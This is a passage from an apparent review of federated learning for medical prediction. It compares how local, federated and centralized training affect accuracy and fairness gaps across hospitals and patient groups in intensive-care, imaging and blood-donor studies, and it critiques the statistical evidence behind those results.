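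Besides local training and FedAvg, they tested Ditto, a method of personalization. Ditto trains a shared model w in the usual way. Each hospital also trains its own model, θₖ, by minimizing

Fₖ(θₖ) + (λ/2) × ‖θₖ − w‖²

where Fₖ is the loss on the hospital's own records. If λ is zero, the hospital gets an ordinary local model. As λ grows, its model moves toward the shared one. In the earlier toy example, hospital 2's death rate was 0.30 and the shared prediction was 0.14. If its loss is (θ − 0.30)²/2, Ditto with λ = 1 would predict 0.22, halfway between them. The penalty has the same form as FedProx's, but a hospital using Ditto keeps its personalized model and sends the server a separate copy of the shared one.

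The table shows the equalized odds difference within each hospital, averaged over hospitals and three training runs. Each cell lists the results for local training, FedAvg and Ditto, in that order. The age groups are patients over 63 and those 63 or younger.

| Data and hours observed | By race | By sex | By age |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, 24 hours | 0.694 / 0.262 / 0.274 | 0.189 / 0.119 / 0.116 | 0.267 / 0.150 / 0.159 |
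| eICU, 48 hours | 0.501 / 0.124 / 0.169 | 0.198 / 0.088 / 0.095 | 0.234 / 0.117 / 0.140 |
| MIMIC-IV, 24 hours | 0.547 / 0.420 / 0.478 | 0.110 / 0.095 / 0.125 | 0.135 / 0.109 / 0.120 |
| MIMIC-IV, 48 hours | 0.545 / 0.442 / 0.525 | 0.112 / 0.108 / 0.079 | 0.151 / 0.110 / 0.126 |

FedAvg had a smaller gap than local training in all 12 comparisons, and Ditto did in 11. Ditto had a smaller gap than FedAvg in only two comparisons, both between men and women. For 24-hour predictions in eICU, no difference between Ditto and FedAvg was statistically significant. In MIMIC-IV, Ditto's improvement over local training in the 24-hour racial gap was also not significant.

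Personalization barely improved accuracy in eICU either. For 24-hour predictions, the AUC was 0.779 with local training, 0.817 with FedAvg and 0.820 with Ditto. Wang and colleagues suggest that a personalized model inherits some of the local model's bias because it lies between the local and shared models.

The benefit also varied widely between hospitals. Compared with local training, Ditto narrowed the racial gap at hospitals whose local models had large gaps, but often widened it where the local gaps were small. Chang and Shokri found the same pattern among US states. In both cases, chance variation in the local gaps could produce part of the pattern.

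Compared with FedAvg, Ditto made little difference at most hospitals, although it still tended to widen the gap where FedAvg's was small.

### How much of the local gap is chance

A difference of 0.694 between racial groups is very large for a model with an AUC of 0.779, but small samples probably explain much of it. Wang and colleagues kept 15% of each hospital's records for testing, so a hospital with 140 deaths would have 21 in its test set. If these deaths followed the racial mix that Tertulino and colleagues found in eICU, about 17 of the 21 patients would be white, two Black, one Hispanic and one from another group. The measured true positive rate for a group with one death can only be 0 or 1.

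The next table shows the average gap in true positive rate that such a hospital would measure if its model worked equally well for everyone. The gap by sex assumes 11 deaths among men and 10 among women.

| Share of deaths detected in every group | Average measured gap by race | Average measured gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.17 |

These gaps are about as large as those Wang and colleagues measured in eICU, where nearly all of the equalized odds difference came from differences in true positive rates. The actual gaps could therefore be much smaller than the published ones.

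The comparison between training methods is also less reliable because chance produces smaller gaps when a model detects fewer deaths, even on the same test patients. If the local models detected 30% of deaths and FedAvg detected 10%, the average measured racial gap would fall from 0.72 to 0.34 even if neither method produced a true gap.

Wang and colleagues report the gaps but not the detection rates behind them, so their results do not rule this out. The racial gap in the share of patients flagged fell from 0.274 to 0.061, possibly because FedAvg flagged fewer patients overall. FedAvg did rank patients more accurately, so it probably helped at least some groups, but the size of any reduction in bias is uncertain.

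At the hospital with the largest racial gap, Wang and colleagues also used integrated gradients, which do not depend on counting deaths, to measure how much each model relied on race. The local model relied on it more than the FedAvg and Ditto models did. This suggests that the local model had learned a pattern specific to its small training set, though the evidence comes from one hospital, which the researchers chose because its gap was so large.

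Tan and colleagues found similar instability when they combined data from eICU hospitals. At hospital 420, accuracy for Black patients and patients in the "other" category sometimes fell even when the extra training data came from the same hospital. Again, a few predictions could account for such a drop.

Combining the hospitals' counts would reduce the noise. The combined eICU test sets used by Tertulino and colleagues contained an average of 225 deaths among Black patients. If a model detects 30% of those deaths, the standard error of its detection rate is about 0.03.

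### Equal accuracy with federated and centralized training

Tertulino and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether federated training loses accuracy compared with centralized training. They predicted deaths from basic patient information and 11 laboratory tests recorded in the first 24 hours. One federation consisted of 49 eICU hospitals with at least 100 deaths each, and the other of 12 care units from the MIMIC-IV hospital, where the emergency department accounted for 79% of stays. They chose each model's settings on separate validation data and repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the patients.

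| Training | AUC, 49 hospitals | AUC, 12 care units |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.819 | 0.886 |
| Centralized | 0.818 | 0.888 |

SCAFFOLD, which corrects for client drift, matched centralized training in eICU. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.000 to 0.003 in SCAFFOLD's favor. FedAvg scored 0.005 lower than centralized training in eICU and 0.014 lower in MIMIC-IV. These differences are small, but they suggest that drift somewhat reduces performance on hospital data, particularly when one client dominates.

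Tertulino and colleagues also broke down the results by patient group, but only for FedAvg and SCAFFOLD. The table gives the eICU figures.

| Patients | Average deaths in test set | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 934 | 0.810 | 0.816 |
| Men | 1,060 | 0.815 | 0.822 |
| Under 65 | 684 | 0.833 | 0.839 |
| 65 or older | 1,311 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| White | 1,545 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Black | 225 | 0.807 | 0.815 |
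| Hispanic | 79 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Asian | 35 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| Other or unknown | 110 | 0.837 | 0.846 |

Without local or centralized figures for these groups, the study cannot show whether federated learning changed the gaps. The gaps could have changed even though the overall AUCs match, because small groups barely affect overall AUC. Asian patients account for 35 of the 1,994 deaths, or 1.8%. If federated training cut by 0.05 the chance that the model gives an Asian patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor, and changed nothing else, the overall AUC would fall by only 0.0009.

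The same loss for Black patients, who account for 11% of deaths, would lower the overall AUC by about 0.006. This drop would be easier to notice, but a gain of 0.007 for white patients would offset it in the overall figure.

The racial gaps in the table may be due to chance. In a single test set, an AUC of 0.80 based on 35 deaths has a standard error of roughly 0.05, about as large as the whole range from 0.800 to 0.846. Averaging over ten splits reduces the error, but by less than ten independent test sets would, because the splits reuse many of the same patients.

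The lower AUC for older patients is based on far more deaths and is unlikely to be due to chance, but federated training may not be the cause. Tertulino and colleagues note that this pattern is common when age itself is a strong predictor, so a centralized model would probably show it too.

SCAFFOLD's advantage over FedAvg was larger for minority patients. In eICU, it raised the AUC by 0.003 for white patients, 0.008 for Black patients and 0.011 for Hispanic patients. In MIMIC-IV, the increase was 0.011 for white patients and 0.053 for Hispanic patients. This could mean that client drift does more harm to smaller groups, which would be an averaging effect. However, the MIMIC-IV test sets had on average only 66 deaths among Hispanic patients. In addition, about 40% of SCAFFOLD's overall advantage in AUC came from using a different local training procedure from FedAvg.

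SCAFFOLD's performance depends heavily on its settings. When Tertulino and colleagues used it with the same local training procedure as the other algorithms, it failed within three rounds on the MIMIC-IV data. Unsuitable settings may also explain why SCAFFOLD was so inaccurate in Chang and Shokri's income experiment.

The choice of when to stop training can also create a difference that looks like an effect of averaging. In the MIMIC-IV federation, FedAvg's AUC was 0.084 lower after the last round than after its best round on the validation data. Tertulino and colleagues point to an earlier comparison on 20 eICU hospitals that used the last round for the federated models but the best point in training for the centralized one. The best federated model's AUC was 0.012 lower than the centralized model's, and the different stopping points may have contributed to the gap.

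### What eICU and MIMIC leave out

Anyone who completes the required training and signs an agreement can use both databases. Death in the hospital is also a fairly reliable outcome, so studies that predict it largely avoid the problem of missed diagnoses. For the same reason, their results may not apply to diseases that hospitals find only by testing.

The eICU studies also leave out most small hospitals. They include only hospitals with at least 100 deaths, so that each has enough for testing. That leaves 49 of the 207 hospitals with usable records, although these have 61% of the stays. Small hospitals have the most to gain from other hospitals' data, so the average benefit of joining a federation could be larger than in these studies.

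Death rates at the remaining hospitals ranged from 5.3% to 17.5%, and Tertulino and colleagues found an AUC of 0.772 at one hospital and 0.871 at another. Some of this gap in AUC is due to chance, since a typical hospital had only about 30 deaths in its test set.

Both studies simulated their federations, so no hospital dropped out because of a technical failure. Tertulino and colleagues filled in missing test results with the median from all the hospitals' training records. A real federation would have to calculate that median without collecting the records in one place. The eICU data come from 2014 and 2015, and both databases cover only the United States.

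### Surgery, falls and smaller datasets

In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, Ren, Park and colleagues (2025) compare patient groups under both federated and centralized training, which few studies do. They used records of 108,486 operations at two University of Florida hospitals to predict nine outcomes, including sepsis, kidney injury and death. In the training data, 14% of patients in Gainesville and 35% in Jacksonville were African American.

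The federated and centralized models showed similar patterns across groups defined by sex, race and age. This is direct evidence against a large averaging effect, at least in a federation of two hospitals from the same health system. The federated models' performance differed significantly by race only for sepsis in Gainesville and death at both hospitals. Some smaller differences could have gone undetected, since only about 2% of operations ended in death.

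Averaging did create a gap between the hospitals for one outcome, a stay of more than 48 hours in intensive care. With information from before surgery, the centralized model had an AUC of 0.89 at both hospitals. The federated models reached 0.90 in Gainesville but only 0.87 in Jacksonville, worse than the 0.89 of Jacksonville's local model.

Such a loss would disproportionately affect African American patients, because Jacksonville treated 49% of the African American patients in the training data but 22% of the white patients.

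Missing data is one likely cause of the lower AUC in Jacksonville. The main procedure code, which helps predict a long stay in intensive care, was missing for 36% of Jacksonville's patients and 5% of Gainesville's. When Ren and colleagues cut Gainesville's training data to the size of Jacksonville's, the AUC in Jacksonville rose to 0.89, but performance in Gainesville fell markedly.

*Bias and Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (Korat, 2025) also compared federated and centralized models, using small public datasets on heart disease, diabetes and obesity with 3, 5 or 10 simulated clients. Most differences in accuracy between men and women were not significant. Only one type of model, on the obesity data, showed consistently significant differences, and it showed them with both federated and centralized training. This suggests that the model or the data caused them, although a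 moderate effect from averaging could easily go unnoticed in datasets this small.

In some federations, the shared model performs too poorly for its effect on group gaps to matter. *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* (2025) predicted falls at two German hospitals, a university hospital with 931,726 patients and a geriatric hospital with 12,773. Falls affected 1.1% of patients at the first and 13.5% at the second. Federated training lowered the AUC at the university hospital from 0.926 to 0.841 and barely changed it at the geriatric hospital (0.735 to 0.737). The university hospital had 73 times as many patients, so supplying most of the data does not always protect a hospital from a poor shared model. The researchers then checked only the two local models for gaps by sex and age, because a hospital would want to use those.

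## Experiments on medical images

In the few imaging experiments that include local models, federated training usually works better for patient groups than local training, as it does with hospital records. However, averaging seems to reduce accuracy more in image models than in models trained on records. Differences in scanners, their settings or image-processing software can also make the same organ look different at two hospitals, a source of bias that tables of records mostly lack.

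Images also contain information that a developer cannot simply delete. Neural networks can recognize the hospital from a chest X-ray, as the tests of pooled data showed, and they can often infer the patient's sex, age and race. Some of the clues may be simple. In *FedMedICL*, Alhamoud and colleagues found clear differences in image contrast between age groups in PAPILA, a collection of eye photographs.

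### How scanner differences become group gaps

Differences between scanners can produce an accuracy gap between patient groups if the groups attend different hospitals. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss* (Alam, Littlefield and colleagues, 2026) used hip X-rays from five US sites, one of which, Site A, had 49% of the Black patients and 13% of the white patients. If Site A's scanner lowered a model's accuracy by three percentage points for everyone there, accuracy across all five sites would be about 1.1 points lower for Black patients than for white patients (3 × 0.36), even if the model treated both groups alike at every site.

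Federated training could amplify bias if it gives too little weight to unusual images. *Fair Federated Medical Image Classification Against Quality Shift* (Wu, Kuang et al., 2025) reports that when a minority of hospitals have lower-quality images, federated models favor the more common high-quality ones.

In *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) tested the effect of scan appearance alone. They divided brain scans from 314 patients among four simulated hospitals and left the scans at one hospital unchanged. At the others, they altered the contrast, rescaled the brightness, or added noise and blur. The models outlined tumors in scans from 55 other patients, with the same alterations. The table gives the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect outline scores 1.

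| Training | Average | Best hospital | Worst hospital | Hospital gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.659 | 0.678 | 0.622 | 0.055 |
| FedAvg | 0.640 | 0.676 | 0.592 | 0.085 |
| FedProx | 0.605 | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.094 |

Even centralized training left a gap of 0.055, and FedAvg widened it by 0.030. FedAvg lowered the score by 0.030 at the worst hospital but by only 0.002 at the best one, so most of the harm does not show in the average score.

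These figures come from one training run per method. Naseer and colleagues repeated the federated training five times with fewer images and again found a FedAvg gap of about 0.09, but they did not repeat the centralized training, so the size of the averaging effect is uncertain. In the repeated runs, the worst hospital scored significantly lower with FedProx (0.487) than with FedAvg (0.502). Naseer and colleagues suggest that if the shared model already favors unaltered scans, FedProx's penalty for moving away from it may keep the worst hospital's copy from adapting.

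*MedFL-Stress* measures robustness to changes in scan appearance, not demographic bias, because it does not compare patient groups. It also includes no models trained at a single hospital, so it cannot show whether the worst-performing hospital would have done better training alone. The alterations to the scans are artificial, but real scans can cause similar problems. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) tested tumor-outlining models at 32 institutions and found that they performed well on average but failed on particular kinds of data.

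The images on which a model performs poorly do not necessarily come from one demographic group. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, which did not use federated training, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted skin images into seven clusters by appearance. A model's AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the six clusters that included cancers. In the two clusters with the lowest AUC, 65% and 30% of patients were over 60, so comparing age groups would not have identified the difficult images.

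### How labeling differences become group gaps

Hospitals can also label similar images differently. In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular*, Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect whether the root of a wisdom tooth overlaps the nerve canal in the jaw. Eight dentists labeled 5,416 images, and each dentist's images formed one client. Among the four dentists who labeled images from the same public dataset, one marked an overlap in 12% of images, and the other three in 36% to 41%.

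If the dentists received random samples, chance would explain a difference of only a few percentage points. But the eight dentists mostly agreed on 50 images they all labeled, so the dentist with the low rate may have received different images.

Suppose that 40% of patients in each of groups A and B have a condition, but that hospital 1 records it in only 12% of its patients. If 20% of group A and 80% of group B attend hospital 1, and the other hospitals label correctly, the recorded rates are 34% for group A and 18% for group B. A model that recognizes images from hospital 1 can learn to predict fewer cases there, and so miss more cases in group B than in group A. Centralized training would have the same problem.

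On a common test set, the dental models had an average AUC of 0.672 with local training, 0.757 with FedAvg and 0.831 with centralized training. FedAvg therefore achieved about half the improvement of centralized training. Labeling differences, the use of images from five datasets, and training the federated model for only five rounds may all have contributed to this gap. Rubak and colleagues did not compare patient groups.

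### Hip and knee X-rays from five sites

Alam and colleagues compared patient groups under both centralized and federated training. They used hip X-rays from 761 patients and knee X-rays from 707, all from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study of joint disease. The five sites that collected the images served as clients. Because the sites belonged to one coordinated study, their images probably differed less than images from independent hospitals would.

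The models outlined bones and joint spaces. The researchers measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both the predicted and true outlines divided by the area inside either one. The group gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest average IoU across groups defined by race (Black or white) and sex.

| Training | Hip IoU | Hip gap | Knee IoU | Knee gap |
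|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.920 | 0.0067 | 0.924 | 0.0093 |
| FedAvg | 0.898 | 0.0093 | 0.912 | 0.0086 |
| FedProx | 0.946 | 0.0020 | 0.962 | 0.0019 |
| FedAvg with privacy noise | 0.913 | 0.0051 | 0.910 | 0.0053 |
| Privacy noise and fairness weights | 0.892 | 0.0136 | 0.924 | 0.0126 |
| Accuracy weights | 0.957 | 0.0014 | 0.947 | 0.0019 |

Compared with centralized training, FedAvg widened the hip gap by 0.0026 and narrowed the knee gap by 0.0007. Both changes are tiny and could easily be due to chance. The hip test set had only about 19 Black men. If IoU had a standard deviation of 0.03 across patients, the average for 19 patients would have a standard error of about 0.007, as large as the gap under centralized training. Alam and colleagues tested differences in accuracy for statistical significance, but not differences in the gaps. They also did not train local models, so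 the study does not show whether the sites gained from joining the federation.

FedProx was more accurate than centralized training and had smaller gaps between groups. Since FedProx can at best remove the harm from client drift, the centralized model could probably have been trained better. Results from balanced curriculum learning, which starts with equal numbers of patients from each group and gradually adds harder images, support this explanation. It raised the centralized model's IoU to 0.966 for both joints and cut the gaps to 0.0004 for hips and 0.0005 for knees. The training method therefore mattered more than whether the images were in one place.

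The privacy noise consists of random numbers that each site adds to its parameters before sending them, to make it harder to learn about individual patients. The fairness weights replace the usual weights based on the number of patients. Site k's weight is proportional to

1 / SERₖ, where SERₖ = (highest error in any group) / (lowest error in any group)

and a group's error is 1 minus its average IoU. A site whose model treats groups equally has a ratio of 1 and gets the most weight.

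When the researchers added these weights to the version with noise, the gaps more than doubled, possibly because the weights barely depended on fairness. The ratios in the overall results were all below 1.12 for these methods. If the ratios at individual sites were as close to 1, every site would have had almost the same weight, and Site A, which had half of the Black hip patients, would have had about 20% of the weight instead of 28%. The ratios could also have varied widely by chance, since one site had only five Black hip patients.

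Unequal influence cannot be the whole explanation, because the accuracy weights were proportional to each site's IoU and so would also have been nearly equal. The accuracy-weighted version had no privacy noise and produced some of the smallest gaps. But adding noise to ordinary FedAvg narrowed both gaps and slightly improved accuracy for hips, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

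The harm from noise is clearer in the experiments where the sites also used balanced curriculum learning and a loss function that increasingly emphasizes difficult images. Without noise, FedAvg had an IoU of 0.974 for hips and 0.948 for knees, with gaps of 0.0004 and 0.0011. With noise, the IoU fell to 0.896 and 0.903, and the gaps grew to 0.0041 and 0.0091. Adding fairness weights to the training with noise reduced the gaps to 0.0028 and 0.0018, but accuracy remained lower than without noise. The study did not test the fairness weights without noise, so we cannot tell from it how well they work by themselves.

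### Eye images and chest X-rays

*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, or standard set of data and tests, for comparing results across patient groups in federated medical imaging. One part has eye images from 16,681 patients at a single Boston hospital, and models use them to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The researchers divided these patients among three simulated sites with slightly different mixes of patients. The other part has 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two public datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which serve as two hospitals. The researchers selected the X-rays so that 40.5% showed disease at each hospital, so knowing which hospital an X-ray came from doesn't help a model predict disease.

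The benchmark includes FedAvg for the eye images but not for the chest X-rays, and it has no centralized models. It compares local and federated training only for FairLoRA, the researchers' own method, and only for race and one type of eye image. In that comparison, federated training raised the AUC by 1 to 3 percentage points on average, both overall and for the separate racial groups.

FairLoRA starts with a large pretrained model and adds a small adjustment to its parameters:

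adjustment for group g = U × S(g) × V

All groups share U and V, but each group has its own S(g), a set of numbers that strengthens or weakens the shared patterns. Choosing the right version therefore requires the patient's race. If race is unknown, the model can use an average of the groups' versions, which lowered the overall AUC by only half a percentage point in one test.

The improvement on chest X-rays was large. At the MIMIC-CXR hospital, PromptFL, a federated method that trains only the text instructions given to the pretrained model, had an AUC of 0.709 for Black patients and 0.817 for white patients. FairLoRA raised these to 0.823 and 0.856, narrowing the gap from 0.108 to 0.033.

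The separate versions for each group may not account for most of FairLoRA's improvement over PromptFL, because FairLoRA also adapts the part of the model that processes images and PromptFL does not. On the eye images, adding an ordinary adjustment that was the same for every group raised PromptFL's overall AUC by 3%. Its score on a measure that penalizes differences between groups rose by 6%.

FairLoRA did not narrow the racial gap at every site. At the third simulated eye site, its AUC was 0.710 for Black patients and 0.788 for white patients, compared with 0.732 and 0.750 for PromptFL. FairLoRA's gap was about four times as large, and its AUC for Black patients was slightly lower than PromptFL's. An average site had only about 160 Black patients in its test set, so that lower AUC could be due to chance.

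The benchmark also tested FairLoRA with one of the three sites missing from each round. AUC fell by 0.003 overall and by 0.020 for Hispanic patients, which is within the variation between runs. The server chose the missing site at random, so this does not test the more serious case in which the same hospital is usually absent.

Two other chest X-ray studies examine differences by sex and age. *FairMed-FL* (2025) divided two public datasets by these characteristics and found that federated training narrowed the gaps between groups and improved performance for the worst-served ones. Its abstract calls the comparison models "centralized", but each was trained on one client's data, so the study compared federated training with local training. The result suggests that joining a federation helps, but it does not isolate the effect of averaging the clients' models.

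Pandl and colleagues found that institutions whose patients came mostly from one group biased the shared model in that group's favor. This fits the expectation that a hospital with many minority patients can improve the model for minority patients elsewhere. It also means the gap between groups depends on which hospitals join.

### Skin images and mammograms

*On the Fairness of Swarm Learning in Skin Lesion Classification* (Fan, Wu and Li, 2021) compares patient groups under all three kinds of training. In swarm learning, a form of federated learning, hospitals combine their models through a shared network instead of a central server. The researchers divided a public collection of 10,015 skin images, covering seven diagnoses, among four simulated hospitals, each with patients of only one sex and age group. They trained the local model only on images from men under 60. The table gives the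 true positive rate, averaged over the seven diagnoses.

| Training | Men | Women | Gap by sex | 60 or older | Under 60 | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.460 | 0.547 | 0.087 | 0.428 | 0.723 | 0.295 |
| Swarm | 0.658 | 0.731 | 0.073 | 0.698 | 0.762 | 0.064 |
| Centralized | 0.680 | 0.893 | 0.213 | 0.752 | 0.900 | 0.148 |

Compared with centralized training, swarm learning reduced the gap in detection rates by 0.140 for sex and 0.084 for age. Fan and colleagues conclude that swarm learning does not amplify bias. But it also detected fewer cases in all four groups, and the gap between men and women shrank mainly because the detection rate for women fell by 0.162. Where a hospital can choose centralized training, it would give every group better care, despite the larger gaps.

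Compared with the local model, swarm learning helped every group and narrowed both gaps. But the local model is an unusually weak baseline, because few hospitals treat only men under 60. The rates are also imprecise. A random fifth of the collection would include only about 23 dermatofibromas, one of the seven diagnoses, so a single image could change the average rate for men or women by about 0.01.

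Skin tone is an obvious concern for these models, but Fan and colleagues compared patients only by sex and age, and Chang and Shokri, like Duan and colleagues, measured gaps only by sex in their skin experiments. A model could work equally well for men and women and still miss more disease on dark skin. Researchers could test for this by comparing local, federated and centralized models on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin images labeled by skin type that *FedMedICL* includes.

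The available evidence on group gaps in mammogram models comes from work without federated training. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) compared results for women with different breast densities, which affect how a mammogram looks and are related to age. It used the average odds difference, which is the mean of the between-group differences in true and false positive rates. For the two fairest methods, this was close to zero on average but ranged from about −0.3 to 0.2 across datasets and density classes.

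### Where images and records agree

Fan and colleagues and *FairMed-FL* found that federated training on images usually improves on local training for the worst-served groups, and Poulain and colleagues found the same for records. Neither kind of data shows that averaging consistently widens gaps between groups. The small changes in opposite directions for hips and knees are consistent with the surgical results from Ren and colleagues.

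Averaging seems to reduce overall performance more for images than for patient records. FedAvg's AUC was 0.074 below that of centralized training for the dental images, but no more than 0.014 below it for the intensive-care records that Tertulino and colleagues used. Fan and colleagues also found a large loss for images, and so did Chang and Shokri in their small skin experiment. Longer or better-tuned training might reduce these losses, and the hip and knee results show that federated image models can match centralized ones.

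Methods that counter drift also give less consistent results on images than on patient records. SCAFFOLD matched centralized training on intensive-care records. FedProx did very well on the hip and knee X-rays, but in *MedFL-Stress* it worsened results at the hospital where they were already worst. The hospitals in that experiment differed only in how their scans looked, so a method that suits one kind of difference may not suit another.

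## Multi-hospital studies: which hospitals and patients gain

A hospital cannot tell from a rise in average performance whether its own patients will be better off. Naseer and colleagues point out that most federated studies report only the average, which can hide a model that consistently fails at one hospital. The studies that report results for each hospital suggest that those with weak local models tend to gain, while those with plenty of data gain little and sometimes lose. Very few of these studies also compare patient groups.

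### Iron deficiency at 25 donation centers

The clearest gains come from a study of blood donors in England. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) predicted iron deficiency from a full blood count, a routine test that measures blood cells but not iron. They used 54,446 samples from 35,315 people in INTERVAL, a trial of how often people can safely give blood. The 25 clients were donation centers, not hospitals, and most donors are healthier than hospital patients.

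The researchers already held all the samples and simulated the federation, so the data did not stay at the centers during the experiment. They had installed their software at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but live training there still needed approval.

The federated method was FedMAP, a form of personalization. Like Ditto, it gives each site its own model and penalizes that model for moving away from the shared one. The difference is that the federation learns part of the penalty during training. For a site with parameters θ and a shared model θ_g, the penalty is

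R = f(θ, θ_g) + α‖θ − θ_g‖² + ε(‖θ‖² + ‖θ_g‖²)

where f is a small neural network and α and ε are constants. FedMAP also replaces the usual weights based on the number of records. A site gets more weight if its model fits its own data well and has a low penalty. A site with unusual patients may therefore have little influence on the shared model, although it still keeps a version fitted to its own data.

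| | Local | FedMAP | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Standard deviation between centers | 0.029 | 0.020 | Not reported |
| Lowest and highest regional median | 0.759, 0.876 | 0.844, 0.909 | Not reported |

FedMAP raised the AUC at 24 of the 25 centers. The AUC fell marginally at the other center, which already had the best local model (AUC 0.898). The average gain was 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.036).

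The centralized model had the same average AUC as FedMAP, so pooling could explain the whole average gain. The cause of the narrower spread between centers is less clear, because the study does not report the spread for the centralized model. The study also did not test ordinary FedAvg, so the contribution of personalization is unknown.

### Do the weakest centers really gain most?

Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues found a correlation of −0.74 between a center's local AUC and its gain from federation, and concluded that centers with poorer local models benefited most. The correlation is weak evidence for this because the gain is itself calculated from the local AUC. The correlations that Chang and Shokri found among US states are weak evidence for the same reason.

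The two standard deviations in the table almost determine the correlation. When one set of values has a standard deviation of 0.029 and the other 0.020, the correlation between the first set and the difference must lie between −0.72 and −1. The reported −0.74 is close to the weakest possible value, so it adds almost nothing to the finding that the spread between centers shrank.

Part of that shrinkage may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A center's local AUC depends partly on chance, for example on which donors were in its training data.

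The study's results are compatible with a federation that helps every center equally. Suppose that federation improves on every center's typical local AUC by exactly 0.027, that these typical AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.020, and that chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.021 to the measured local AUCs. The measured local AUCs would then have a standard deviation of √(0.020² + 0.021²) = 0.029, the federated ones would have a standard deviation of 0.020, and the correlation between local AUC and gain would be −0.72. These figures are almost identical to the published ones.

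The gains could still matter to patients. Replacing a poor local model helps even if it is poor only because of an unlucky training sample. But in that case, traits such as older equipment or more complicated patients would not predict which centers gain.

Regression to the mean does not explain why 24 centers improved, because without a real average benefit only about half of all centers would have. It may not explain the gain in the weakest region either, where the median rose from 0.759 to at least 0.844. Luck of the size assumed above would rarely produce a gain that large, at least three times the average, although a regional median may depend on only one or two centers.

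A better test would be to train local models on two separate samples from each center, using one to rank the centers and the other to measure their gains. Researchers could also check whether the gain depends on a center's number of training samples, since luck does not affect that number.

Some of the remaining spread between centers is probably due to chance too. The average center had about 2,200 samples. If it tested the model on a fifth of them, and 19% of those came from donors with iron deficiency, an AUC of 0.872 would have a standard error of about 0.026. That is larger than the standard deviation of 0.020 between centers.

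### The same task in a live federation

In *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team then trained models across two real institutions: Amsterdam University Medical Centre and NHS Blood and Transplant, the English blood service. The blood service again used the INTERVAL data. Each site converted its blood counts into 256 numbers with the same pretrained model, and the federation trained only a small classifier on those numbers.

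Compared with local training, FedAvg lowered AUC at both sites, while FedMAP raised it from 0.947 to 0.959 in Amsterdam and from 0.856 to 0.867 at the blood service. The gap between the sites stayed at about 0.09, which is more consistent with equal gains across sites than with the weaker site catching up.

Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues attribute the losses to FedAvg's weighting of sites by sample count. Amsterdam supplied 59% of the training samples and so had 59% of the weight, but only 2.8% of its samples showed iron deficiency, compared with 19.5% at the blood service. About five-sixths of the iron-deficient samples therefore came from the site with less weight. This could explain the loss at the blood service, but it is a poor explanation for the loss in Amsterdam, which had more weight.

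Client drift may explain more of FedAvg's performance loss. Each site made ten passes through its data in every round, and FedProx, which limits drift, recovered part of the loss. The study had no centralized model for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from averaging and how much from fitting one model to two such different populations.

The result also depends on the measure. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of people with the condition whom the model correctly identifies, and the share of people without it whom the model correctly rules out. At the blood service, all three federated methods, including FedAvg, improved balanced accuracy. In Amsterdam, the local model had the highest balanced accuracy (0.896, against 0.890 for FedMAP).

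The gap between the sites may reflect who was tested much more than how the model was trained. The blood service tested all donors in the trial and excluded those with established anemia, so its cases were mild and hard to detect. Doctors in Amsterdam mostly ordered the test when they had a reason to, which favors more severe cases.

Both sites also defined iron deficiency as a level of the protein ferritin below 15 micrograms per liter. Inflammation raises ferritin whether or not a patient has enough iron, so doctors often use a cutoff of 30 to allow for it. Inflammation was much more common among the hospital patients. Among people classified as having enough iron, the median ferritin was 602 in Amsterdam and 39 at the blood service. The shared cutoff probably missed some iron-deficient patients in Amsterdam, and tests on the same labels would not reveal this.

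Live federations can also lose sites for reasons that simulations usually leave out. The software used in both iron-deficiency studies checks each site's permission before every round and excludes any site whose ethics approval has expired. This protects patients' rights, but a site that misses rounds has less influence on the model.

### Hospitals that already have enough data

A hospital or registry with a good local model has less to gain. Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, in *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, trained a federated logistic regression on Danish and Norwegian registry data to predict deaths in the year after surgery. They compared it with a separate model for each country. The table gives the AUC.

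| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norwegian | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |

The federated model did not outperform either country's own model. In Norway, its AUC was 0.011 lower than that of the Norwegian model, although the confidence intervals overlap heavily. It performed almost exactly like the Danish model in both countries, possibly because Denmark supplied more patients, as its narrower confidence intervals suggest.

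Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning improved generalizability, meaning that performance varied less between Denmark and Norway. The federated model's AUC differed by 0.014 between the two countries' patients, compared with 0.015 for the Danish model and 0.018 for the Norwegian one. These differences are tiny, and the difference would be smaller still, at 0.004, if each country used its own model.

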